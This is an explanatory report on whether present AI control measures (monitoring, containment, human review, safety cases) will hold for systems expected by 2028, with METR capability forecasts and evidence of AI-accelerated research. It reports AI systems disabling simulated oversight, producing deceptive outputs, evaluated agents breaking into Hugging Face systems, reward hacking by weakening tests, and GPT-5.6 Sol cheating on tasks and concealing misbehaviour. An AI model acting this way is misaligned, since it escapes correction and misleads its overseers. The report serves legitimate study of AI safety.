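# Whether current ways of controlling AI will work on the systems expected by 2028

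## The question and what it means to control an AI system

AI control is people's ability to direct, constrain and stop an AI system, even if the system does not share their aims. AI companies try to keep this ability with safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour. They test a system before release, monitor what it does in use, limit which machines and data it can reach, and ask people to review its work. Engineers designed these safeguards for the systems of 2026 and the few years before. Many forecasts for 2028 describe far more capable systems, and researchers disagree about whether the same safeguards would work on them.

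A software company might use an AI system to fix bugs. The system reads the company's code, edits it, runs tests and logs in to some of the servers. A second AI model scans the record of these actions. The first system's account cannot open the customer database, and an engineer reads every change before it goes live. These controls work tolerably well today, partly because the system loses track of what it is doing on long jobs and makes mistakes that an engineer can spot.

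The company could keep the same arrangement but replace the system with one that writes better code than the engineer, works for weeks without help and thoroughly understands how the monitoring works. The engineer would still read every change but would no longer understand all of them. Would the company still control the system?

### The basic terms

The bug-fixing system is an agent, which is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot produces, whereas an agent takes actions itself, so its errors directly affect real machines. Companies often build agents on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the frontier models of 2028 will not be those of 2026.

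Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of data and then refine it, in part by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. For the coding agent, the score might be the share of tests that its code passes. That score is only a proxy for what the company wants, because the agent can raise it by weakening the tests instead of repairing the bug.

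The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes two experiments in which AI systems learned to score well without learning what the researchers intended. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In the other, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

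Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. An aim here is whatever the system's behaviour consistently works towards, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. The coin agent was misaligned even though it moved around competently. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly makes the same distinction between misalignment and incompetence in a brief on AI agents, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Better planning and problem-solving will often fix a system that fails through ignorance or random error, but they can strengthen the unwanted behaviour of a system that pursues the wrong objective.

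Oversight means finding out what a system is doing or is disposed to do. In the example, it includes the monitoring model, the engineer's review and the tests that the developer ran before release. Containment means limiting what the system can reach, for example by closing the customer database to the agent or running it without internet access. With oversight alone, the company could end up with an accurate record of damage it had no way to prevent. If it relied only on containment, it would not know what the agent was trying to do within those limits. Containment also makes the agent less useful, since it cannot repair a server that it cannot reach.

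Control is also distinct from alignment. A misaligned agent is under control if it operates behind strong safeguards. A perfectly aligned agent with unrestricted access to a company's servers might never do any harm, but it would not be under control, because the company would be relying on its good conduct.

### Loss of control, and where current systems stand

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. If a coding agent escaped its restrictions on a Friday and engineers shut it down on Monday,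 the episode might meet the panel's definition but would not meet the stricter one.

On the stricter definition, Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". Loss of control would require the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. They found that models had produced deceptive outputs and disabled simulated oversight in laboratories, but that these attempts typically failed in basic ways or were detected. Agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks, and models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. Loss of control would require a system to combine several of these abilities over a long period outside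 the laboratory.

That judgement dates from February 2026, and some of the evidence for it was older. The replication results in the report's chart came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models had already overtaken. According to the report, the length of the tasks agents could handle was growing quickly. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system.

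The two statements are compatible. People stopped the July incident, so it did not meet the February definition, but it makes the reassuring part of the February judgement harder to rely on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable. According to *AI industry debate*, published by The Korea Times in September 2026, there is no consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is and no widely accepted estimate of how soon one could come.

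### Three grounds for calling a system safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specified setting. Six industries in the UK already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one could look like for advanced AI and groups the possible arguments by their basis for concluding that a system is safe.

The simplest ground is **inability**, meaning that the system could not do serious harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To show this, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system or misuse it) lists the ways someone could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans either. Developers train the system on the proxy tasks and check that it still fails. For the coding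 agent, a proxy task might be breaking into a mock copy of the customer database. A known weakness of this argument is that the red team can miss a way to cause harm, or someone can later get more out of the model by surrounding it with better software.

In a **control** argument, developers accept that the system could do harm without safeguards, and argue that the safeguards would stop it. The procedure is much the same, except that the red team works with the safeguards switched on. Developers also make the conservative assumption that the system will pursue its best available strategy for causing the harm. The company can make this argument without believing that its coding agent is hostile, as long as it shows that a hostile one would fail to cause the harm.

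The remaining ground is **trust**. Here the system could do harm, the safeguards might not stop it, and the developers argue that it will behave as intended anyway. They need evidence of consistently good behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, and a reason to expect it to continue. Clymer and colleagues see several obstacles. Testing may never sample the rare input that sets off disastrous behaviour. Conditions in use differ from conditions in tests. The system might also be behaving well only until a good opportunity to misbehave comes along, and they think that ruling this out will probably take fundamental research advances. (They list deference as a fourth category, in which AI advisors vouch for other AI systems. Since somebody first has to establish that the advisors deserve trust, it is really an extension of the trust argument.)

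Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trust, because an inability argument lasts only as long as the system keeps failing the tasks, and the industry is spending its money on making systems more capable. The shift has already begun in one area. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies could no longer rely on inability for that risk, so they had to rely on the safeguards.

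Control arguments have the same weakness, though less obviously. They also depend on what the system is capable of, since they claim that it cannot get past *these particular measures*. As capability grows, inability arguments fail, and control arguments weaken unless the safeguards improve too. Only trust arguments set no limit on how capable the system can be, but trustworthiness is very hard to demonstrate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that control and trust arguments lack well-established methods and have not been stress-tested in the real world, and that the stakes will be higher by the time developers depend on them. Clymer and colleagues rated example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they extend to very powerful systems, and none earned full marks on all three.

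### Two readings of the question

"Will today's safeguards work on the systems of 2028?" can mean two different things, and they can have different answers.

On the calendar reading, the question is whether today's safeguards would work on whatever systems exist in 2028. Taken strictly, this is a bit artificial, because developers will revise their safeguards in the meantime, but it is still a useful way to ask how much those safeguards will have to change.

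The capability reading fixes the level of ability and lets the date move. Suppose AI takes over part of the work of developing AI, and systems reach the level forecast for 2028 a year early. Much safeguard work, such as running long trials, hiring reviewers or rebuilding a data centre's security, would still proceed at its usual speed. A safeguard that takes 18 months to go from idea to tested use would be ready six months early if the dangerous level of capability is 24 months away, but six months late if that level is 12 months away, even though it would still be ready by 2028.

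In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that automated research could accelerate itself and leave "very little calendar time" in which to notice problems and react. They also assume that general capabilities will not jump sharply without correspondingly large increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort. If so, developers can still test their safeguards at each step up in capability. But the assumption places no limit on how quickly those steps follow one another, so developers could still run out of time to respond. To keep up, they suggest, AI may have to take on more of the safety work itself.

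### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting present safeguards to fail runs as follows.

1. AI systems will become far more capable than those of 2026.
2. Present safeguards work partly because present systems are limited.
3. Developers will not have adequate replacements ready in time.
4. Development will not wait for the replacements.

If all four claims are true, developers will at some point run systems that their safeguards cannot reliably control. Anyone who thinks this won't happen has to reject at least one of them.

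Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI capabilities at the human level. In July, the UN panel warned that agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, according to Global Issues in *'The science is here'* (2026). Some people in the industry expect trouble much sooner than 2028. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards, The Korea Times reported. Optimists reply that shortages of data or energy could slow or halt progress. Bengio and colleagues accept that as one plausible path to 2030, alongside steady progress and dramatic acceleration, and they note that some experts think AI systems will never develop the abilities needed for loss of control.

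The example at the start supports the second premise, since an engineer's review depends on understanding the code. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats it as an open question whether present safeguards will hold against agents that understand them and can plan ways past them. An optimist can reply that better AI also makes better monitors, which Shah and colleagues themselves count on. Some containment may also depend less than review does on the system being weak. An agent that is never given a password doesn't have it, however well it writes code, at least until it finds another way in. *a visual explainer*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes how this dispute tends to stall, with one side insisting that advanced AI will be better at defeating safeguards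 and the other that it will help build better ones. Both can be true, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger, and when.

Whether replacements will be ready is partly a matter of judgement, because the research is unfinished. Yoshua Bengio said in September 2026 that the leading companies admit to catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). This is the view of one eminent and worried scientist, and it describes the present, while the premise is about the next two years. Optimists expect gradual progress to give developers repeated chances to find and fix failures, with AI doing a growing share of the work. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards.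 She adds that those practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

Competition may make it hard for companies to wait. Bengio told the Security Council that they describe themselves as locked in a race. Bengio and colleagues write that competition can push companies to trim limits on an agent's access and permissions, even in a single deployment, because those limits take time and money. Optimists answer that companies and governments can choose to slow down, and Amodei has called for the industry to do so, though his call doesn't itself slow the industry.

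The argument needs all four premises, so it is weaker than its most convincing one. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion only about 41%. But the premises are not independent. Faster progress makes the first premise more likely and also leaves less time for replacements, and a race between companies affects the first, third and fourth together. That person should therefore give the conclusion a chance between 41% and 80%, probably not near the bottom of that range.

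The conclusion also doesn't imply that a catastrophe will happen. If safeguards can't control a system, harm follows only if the system is misaligned or someone directs it to do damage. If all four premises came true, developers could no longer argue that their systems are safe because they are unable to cause harm or because they are controlled, and would have to argue that the systems can be trusted.

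## How capable AI systems are expected to be in 2028

AI systems are forecast to become far more capable than those of 2026, and most attempts to quantify this start from a chart maintained by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the trend continues, models in early 2028 will complete software tasks that take a person between three weeks and nearly two years. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how quickly the horizon will keep doubling.

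### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the average time of those who succeed, calculated as a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program marks each attempt, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

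Agents succeed at most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. To summarise this pattern, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. Those two figures imply a b of about 0.5, which makes the curve shallow. Going from a task at the model's 50% horizon to one four times longer would lower its chance of success only from a half to about a third.

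A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 (whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes) always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is what a new hire could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the project would need less time.

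### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Announced | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January announcement of a larger task set (METR 2026). In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made recent models look slightly better than they were, so the value for Claude Opus 4.6 is now 12 hours rather than the 14 that Todd gives. The value for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that task set.

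METR needed harder tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results on a new set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, rounded and slightly out of date, because OpenAI launched a successor three days before METR published its results, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

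The Astra figure of one working week, or 40 hours, still allows a rough check on the trend. Growth from 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 24 hours by September with a seven-month doubling time, 40 with a four-month doubling time, and a little over 60 with an 89-day doubling time. The match with four months may be partly luck, because METR changed the tasks in between, but it is evidence against growth having fallen back to its older, slower rate by the autumn.

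### Carrying the trend to February 2028

METR's January figures put the horizon's doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Forecasters therefore have to decide how much history to use. A horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every d months reaches 12 × 2^(24/d) hours after two years. The table assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | 50% horizon in February 2028 | In working time |
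|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 130 hours | three weeks |
| 4 months | 6 | about 770 hours | four and a half months |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 1,200 hours | seven months |
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 3,500 hours | a year and eight months |

The slowest and fastest rows differ by a factor of 27, although both rates come from METR's data. Even a small technical change, METR's switch to a new task set, nearly tripled the forecast. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give about 1,250 hours in 2028.

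The date when AI systems reach a horizon of 770 hours also depends on the doubling time. They reach it around July 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in February 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in August 2029 if it doubles every seven months. The deadline for a team building a safeguard against systems of that capability therefore varies by about two years.

Time horizons are much shorter at 80% reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour, and METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. By February 2028, the 80% horizon would be about 11 hours if it doubled every seven months, 64 hours if every four months, and 300 hours if every 89 days. With a four-month doubling time, an early 2028 model would have a 50% chance of completing a job that takes a person several months of work, but an 80% chance only for jobs of about a week and a half.

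### A second yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 37 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. Because it includes newer, harder benchmarks, it can still distinguish between the best models when they get nearly everything right on older ones, whereas METR's task set ran out of tasks hard enough to do this. However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, as an hour of work does.

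Todd reports that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview roughly on that trend, but they are conversions of Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, so they aren't an independent measurement. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which had been rising by about 15 points a year before late 2025, the same model appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on high scores in Epoch's.

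The trend in AI progress looks steadier when the data cover more companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that recent progress at Anthropic was nearly twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers.

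If the index keeps rising at its post-2024 rate, the best models will improve as much between early 2026 and early 2028 as they did between early 2024 and early 2026. In early 2024, the time horizons METR measured for GPT-4 were still under four minutes. The index therefore also suggests a very large change by 2028, and this projection doesn't require guessing how long untimed tasks would take a person.

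### Who expects what, and when

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts when an AI company will have an "automated coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in 2025. In April 2026 he moved his median date, by which he thinks there is a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the doubling time, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

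A working year is about 2,000 hours, so an 80% horizon of 1 hour has to double eleven times to reach a working year. At four months per doubling, that takes until autumn 2029. To meet Todd's date of mid-2028, the doubling time has to keep shrinking. One reason it might, according to Todd, is that an agent that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks may need little more to manage several months. A reader of his post replied that junior programmers who handle a multi-week job well are not necessarily ready to run a project of a million lines of code. The objection seems strong for people, but it is unknown whether AI systems improve in the same order.

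The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards an AI system that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. OpenAI knows its unreleased models better than outsiders do, but it also uses such goals to raise money, so the target is better evidence of what the company is trying to do than of when it will succeed.

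Broader surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on past questions) when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In the June 2026 results, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, answered two questions with less demanding definitions. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

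At the other extreme, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people may look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside evaluators disputed this. Astra scored 99.9% on a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, but only 62.7% with the neutral software its organisers use to compare models.

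Dates for AGI run from 2026 to 2050, and much of the spread comes from differing definitions. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 without contradicting the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, because a system that can replace a company's programmers can still be poor at legal work. The automated coder is the more relevant milestone for safeguards that rely on engineers reviewing code.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

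METR has the least data on very long tasks, which matter most for the forecast. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the rest. Todd puts the longest task at 30 hours, so a forecast of 770 hours extends the curve to tasks about 25 times longer than any in the set. The uncertainty was already large at the end of 2025, when METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to just over 12. The November set adds much longer tasks, but it again relies on estimates instead of timed human work.

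Cheating has made measurement harder still. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. It exploited faults in the test or used methods the task had ruled out. Under METR's standard rule, which counts such attempts as failures, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is a year and a half of progress, so the choice of how to score cheating changes the forecast almost as much as the choice of trend.

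Critics also question how well results on tidy tasks predict performance on real work. Developers can train models intensively on tasks that a program can mark, and most of METR's tasks can be marked this way. Its November update included some that cannot. METR staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis also found that models did poorly on long, realistic assignments in eleven fields, from chip design to finance. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, and every model scored zero in law, as Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports. Safety filters lowered some scores, including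 those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but SemiAnalysis did not attribute the law results to them.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to argue that the 80% horizon there grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and that the gap is widening. This is probably the best evidence against the steep forecasts in the table, because it concerns the work that AI is forecast to take over. But it covers only a few months at one company. Staff may also give harder jobs to better models, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved.

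The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, objects to METR's 50% success threshold because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR replies, in effect, that the choice of threshold hardly affects the rate of growth. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was nearly four doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about 15 months of growth if horizons double every four months. Requiring 80% success therefore delays the forecast by more than a year but does not invalidate it. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

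Growth could also slow if growth in its inputs slows. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Todd worries that Claude Mythos Preview may owe its strength to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating. But even if the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2026 and only every seven months after that, it would reach about 270 hours by February 2028, or nearly seven weeks of work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, the trend could continue for two more years, because an agent can write and repair software for weeks without matching people at everything else.

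Forecasters have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of no more than 1.3 times for the year. The boldest forecasters have overestimated progress. Kokotajlo says events have moved at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*.

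For software work that a program can check, a horizon of several weeks or more by early 2028 seems likely, because it holds with either the seven-month doubling time or a slowdown of the kind Ord expects. Several months is plausible. Predictions of a year or more assume either the steepest measured trend or growth that speeds up further. There is no comparable trend to extend for work that depends on judgement.

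### What a time horizon does not measure

METR's method does not test whether a model could get past a safeguard. The tasks have clear instructions and clear criteria for success, and nobody tries to stop the agent. METR separately studies whether monitors can catch agents that try to evade them, and describes that work as preliminary.

The two abilities overlap. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, horizons have grown mainly because models became more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were somewhat reassured that agents lost track of their progress on long tasks, but rising horizons mean this weakness is going away.

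How dangerous a 50% success rate is depends on the safeguard. If nobody notices failed attempts, an agent with a 50% chance on each of ten independent tries will almost certainly succeed at least once. If the first failure leads to a shutdown and the plan has five steps, a 50% chance at each step gives the agent a 3% chance of completing the plan, and an 80% chance at each step gives it 33%. The 80% horizon, or a stricter one, is therefore the more useful measure when detection is good.

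A time horizon also doesn't measure what a model is inclined to do. By METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly shorter horizon than Claude Opus 4.6, yet it cheated at a record rate, and METR noted that it concealed misbehaviour. METR had concentrated on capability because it thinks that, for current models, limited capability does more than alignment to prevent catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models become more capable.

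## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The forecasts for 2028 mostly extend past growth, which came mostly from the work of human researchers. If AI systems now do a meaningful share of that work, the capabilities expected in 2028 could arrive early. The best evidence that they do comes from Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because it was using its own AI to do research. The finding covers only one company, and Anthropic kept most of the supporting evidence out of the public version.

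### The feedback loop and what could damp it

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work. A weaker form of the loop can begin while people are still running the research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes how a company that hands part of its coding and experiments to its current model finishes the next one sooner. That next model is better at research and takes over more of the work, so the one after it also arrives sooner. Each round leaves the company less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

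AI could speed up its own development a great deal if it matched the best human researchers. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may drive the biggest innovations in AI today, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company could run thousands or millions of copies of an equally good AI researcher. Research based on interviews with people in the field suggests that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. The extreme case, in which each improvement speeds up the next, is called an intelligence explosion.

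AI's ability to speed up its own development is limited because researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments need computing power. Suppose a project takes five days of writing code and five days of waiting for an experiment to run. If an AI system writes the code ten times faster, the coding takes half a day but the experiment still takes five. The project then takes 5.5 days instead of 10, which is less than twice as fast.

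Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy improvements first. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each improvement doubles the speed of later research. If each takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is helping. AI can therefore speed up research for a while without causing an intelligence explosion.

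### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to the summary Zvi quotes, they saw data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, its headcount, the volume of code and spending on AI agents, as well as test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

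Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At its old rate, the company would have needed about two years to make the past year's progress.

This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Zvi thinks the newer data rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone could still argue for that view using public models alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not yet released.

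Based on the index and other evidence, METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Even 1.3 times would be a real acceleration, though a much less alarming one.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but none of them explains why it has lasted so long. METR's best guess is that AI use now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, and without AI it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. Infobae notes that METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain. METR also thinks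 other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

Anthropic's researchers still run the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic is therefore not yet engaged in recursive self-improvement as defined above, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

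METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one. But its understanding of these potential bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in this conclusion.

METR's estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

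### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic said the confidential information it was removing could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap", ETV Bharat reports.

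The redactions weaken some findings more than others. Readers can see the index scores behind the 1.9 figure, but not most of the reasoning behind the 80% attributed to AI or the analysis of bottlenecks. Those two findings matter most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

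KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an obvious reason to want investors to believe in rapid progress. But METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which a company trying to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to do.

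### From a doubled pace to tenfold research labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Cotra assumes that training compute is still growing at its old rate, so software has to supply all of the extra progress. For overall progress to double, software progress must become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not be responsible for all of it.
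2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics. Software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experiment compute. If experiment compute isn't growing any faster than before, doubling software progress takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times.
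3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, each improvement takes more work than it would have at the start, so the labour needed just to keep that pace has grown. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times, and adds that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Cotra uses the term tenfold labour to mean the equivalent of every researcher getting ten days for each day that passes outside the company, with reading, thinking and meetings all sped up equally. This differs from giving each researcher ten colleagues, since ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work per hour as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speedup by hiring any number of people.

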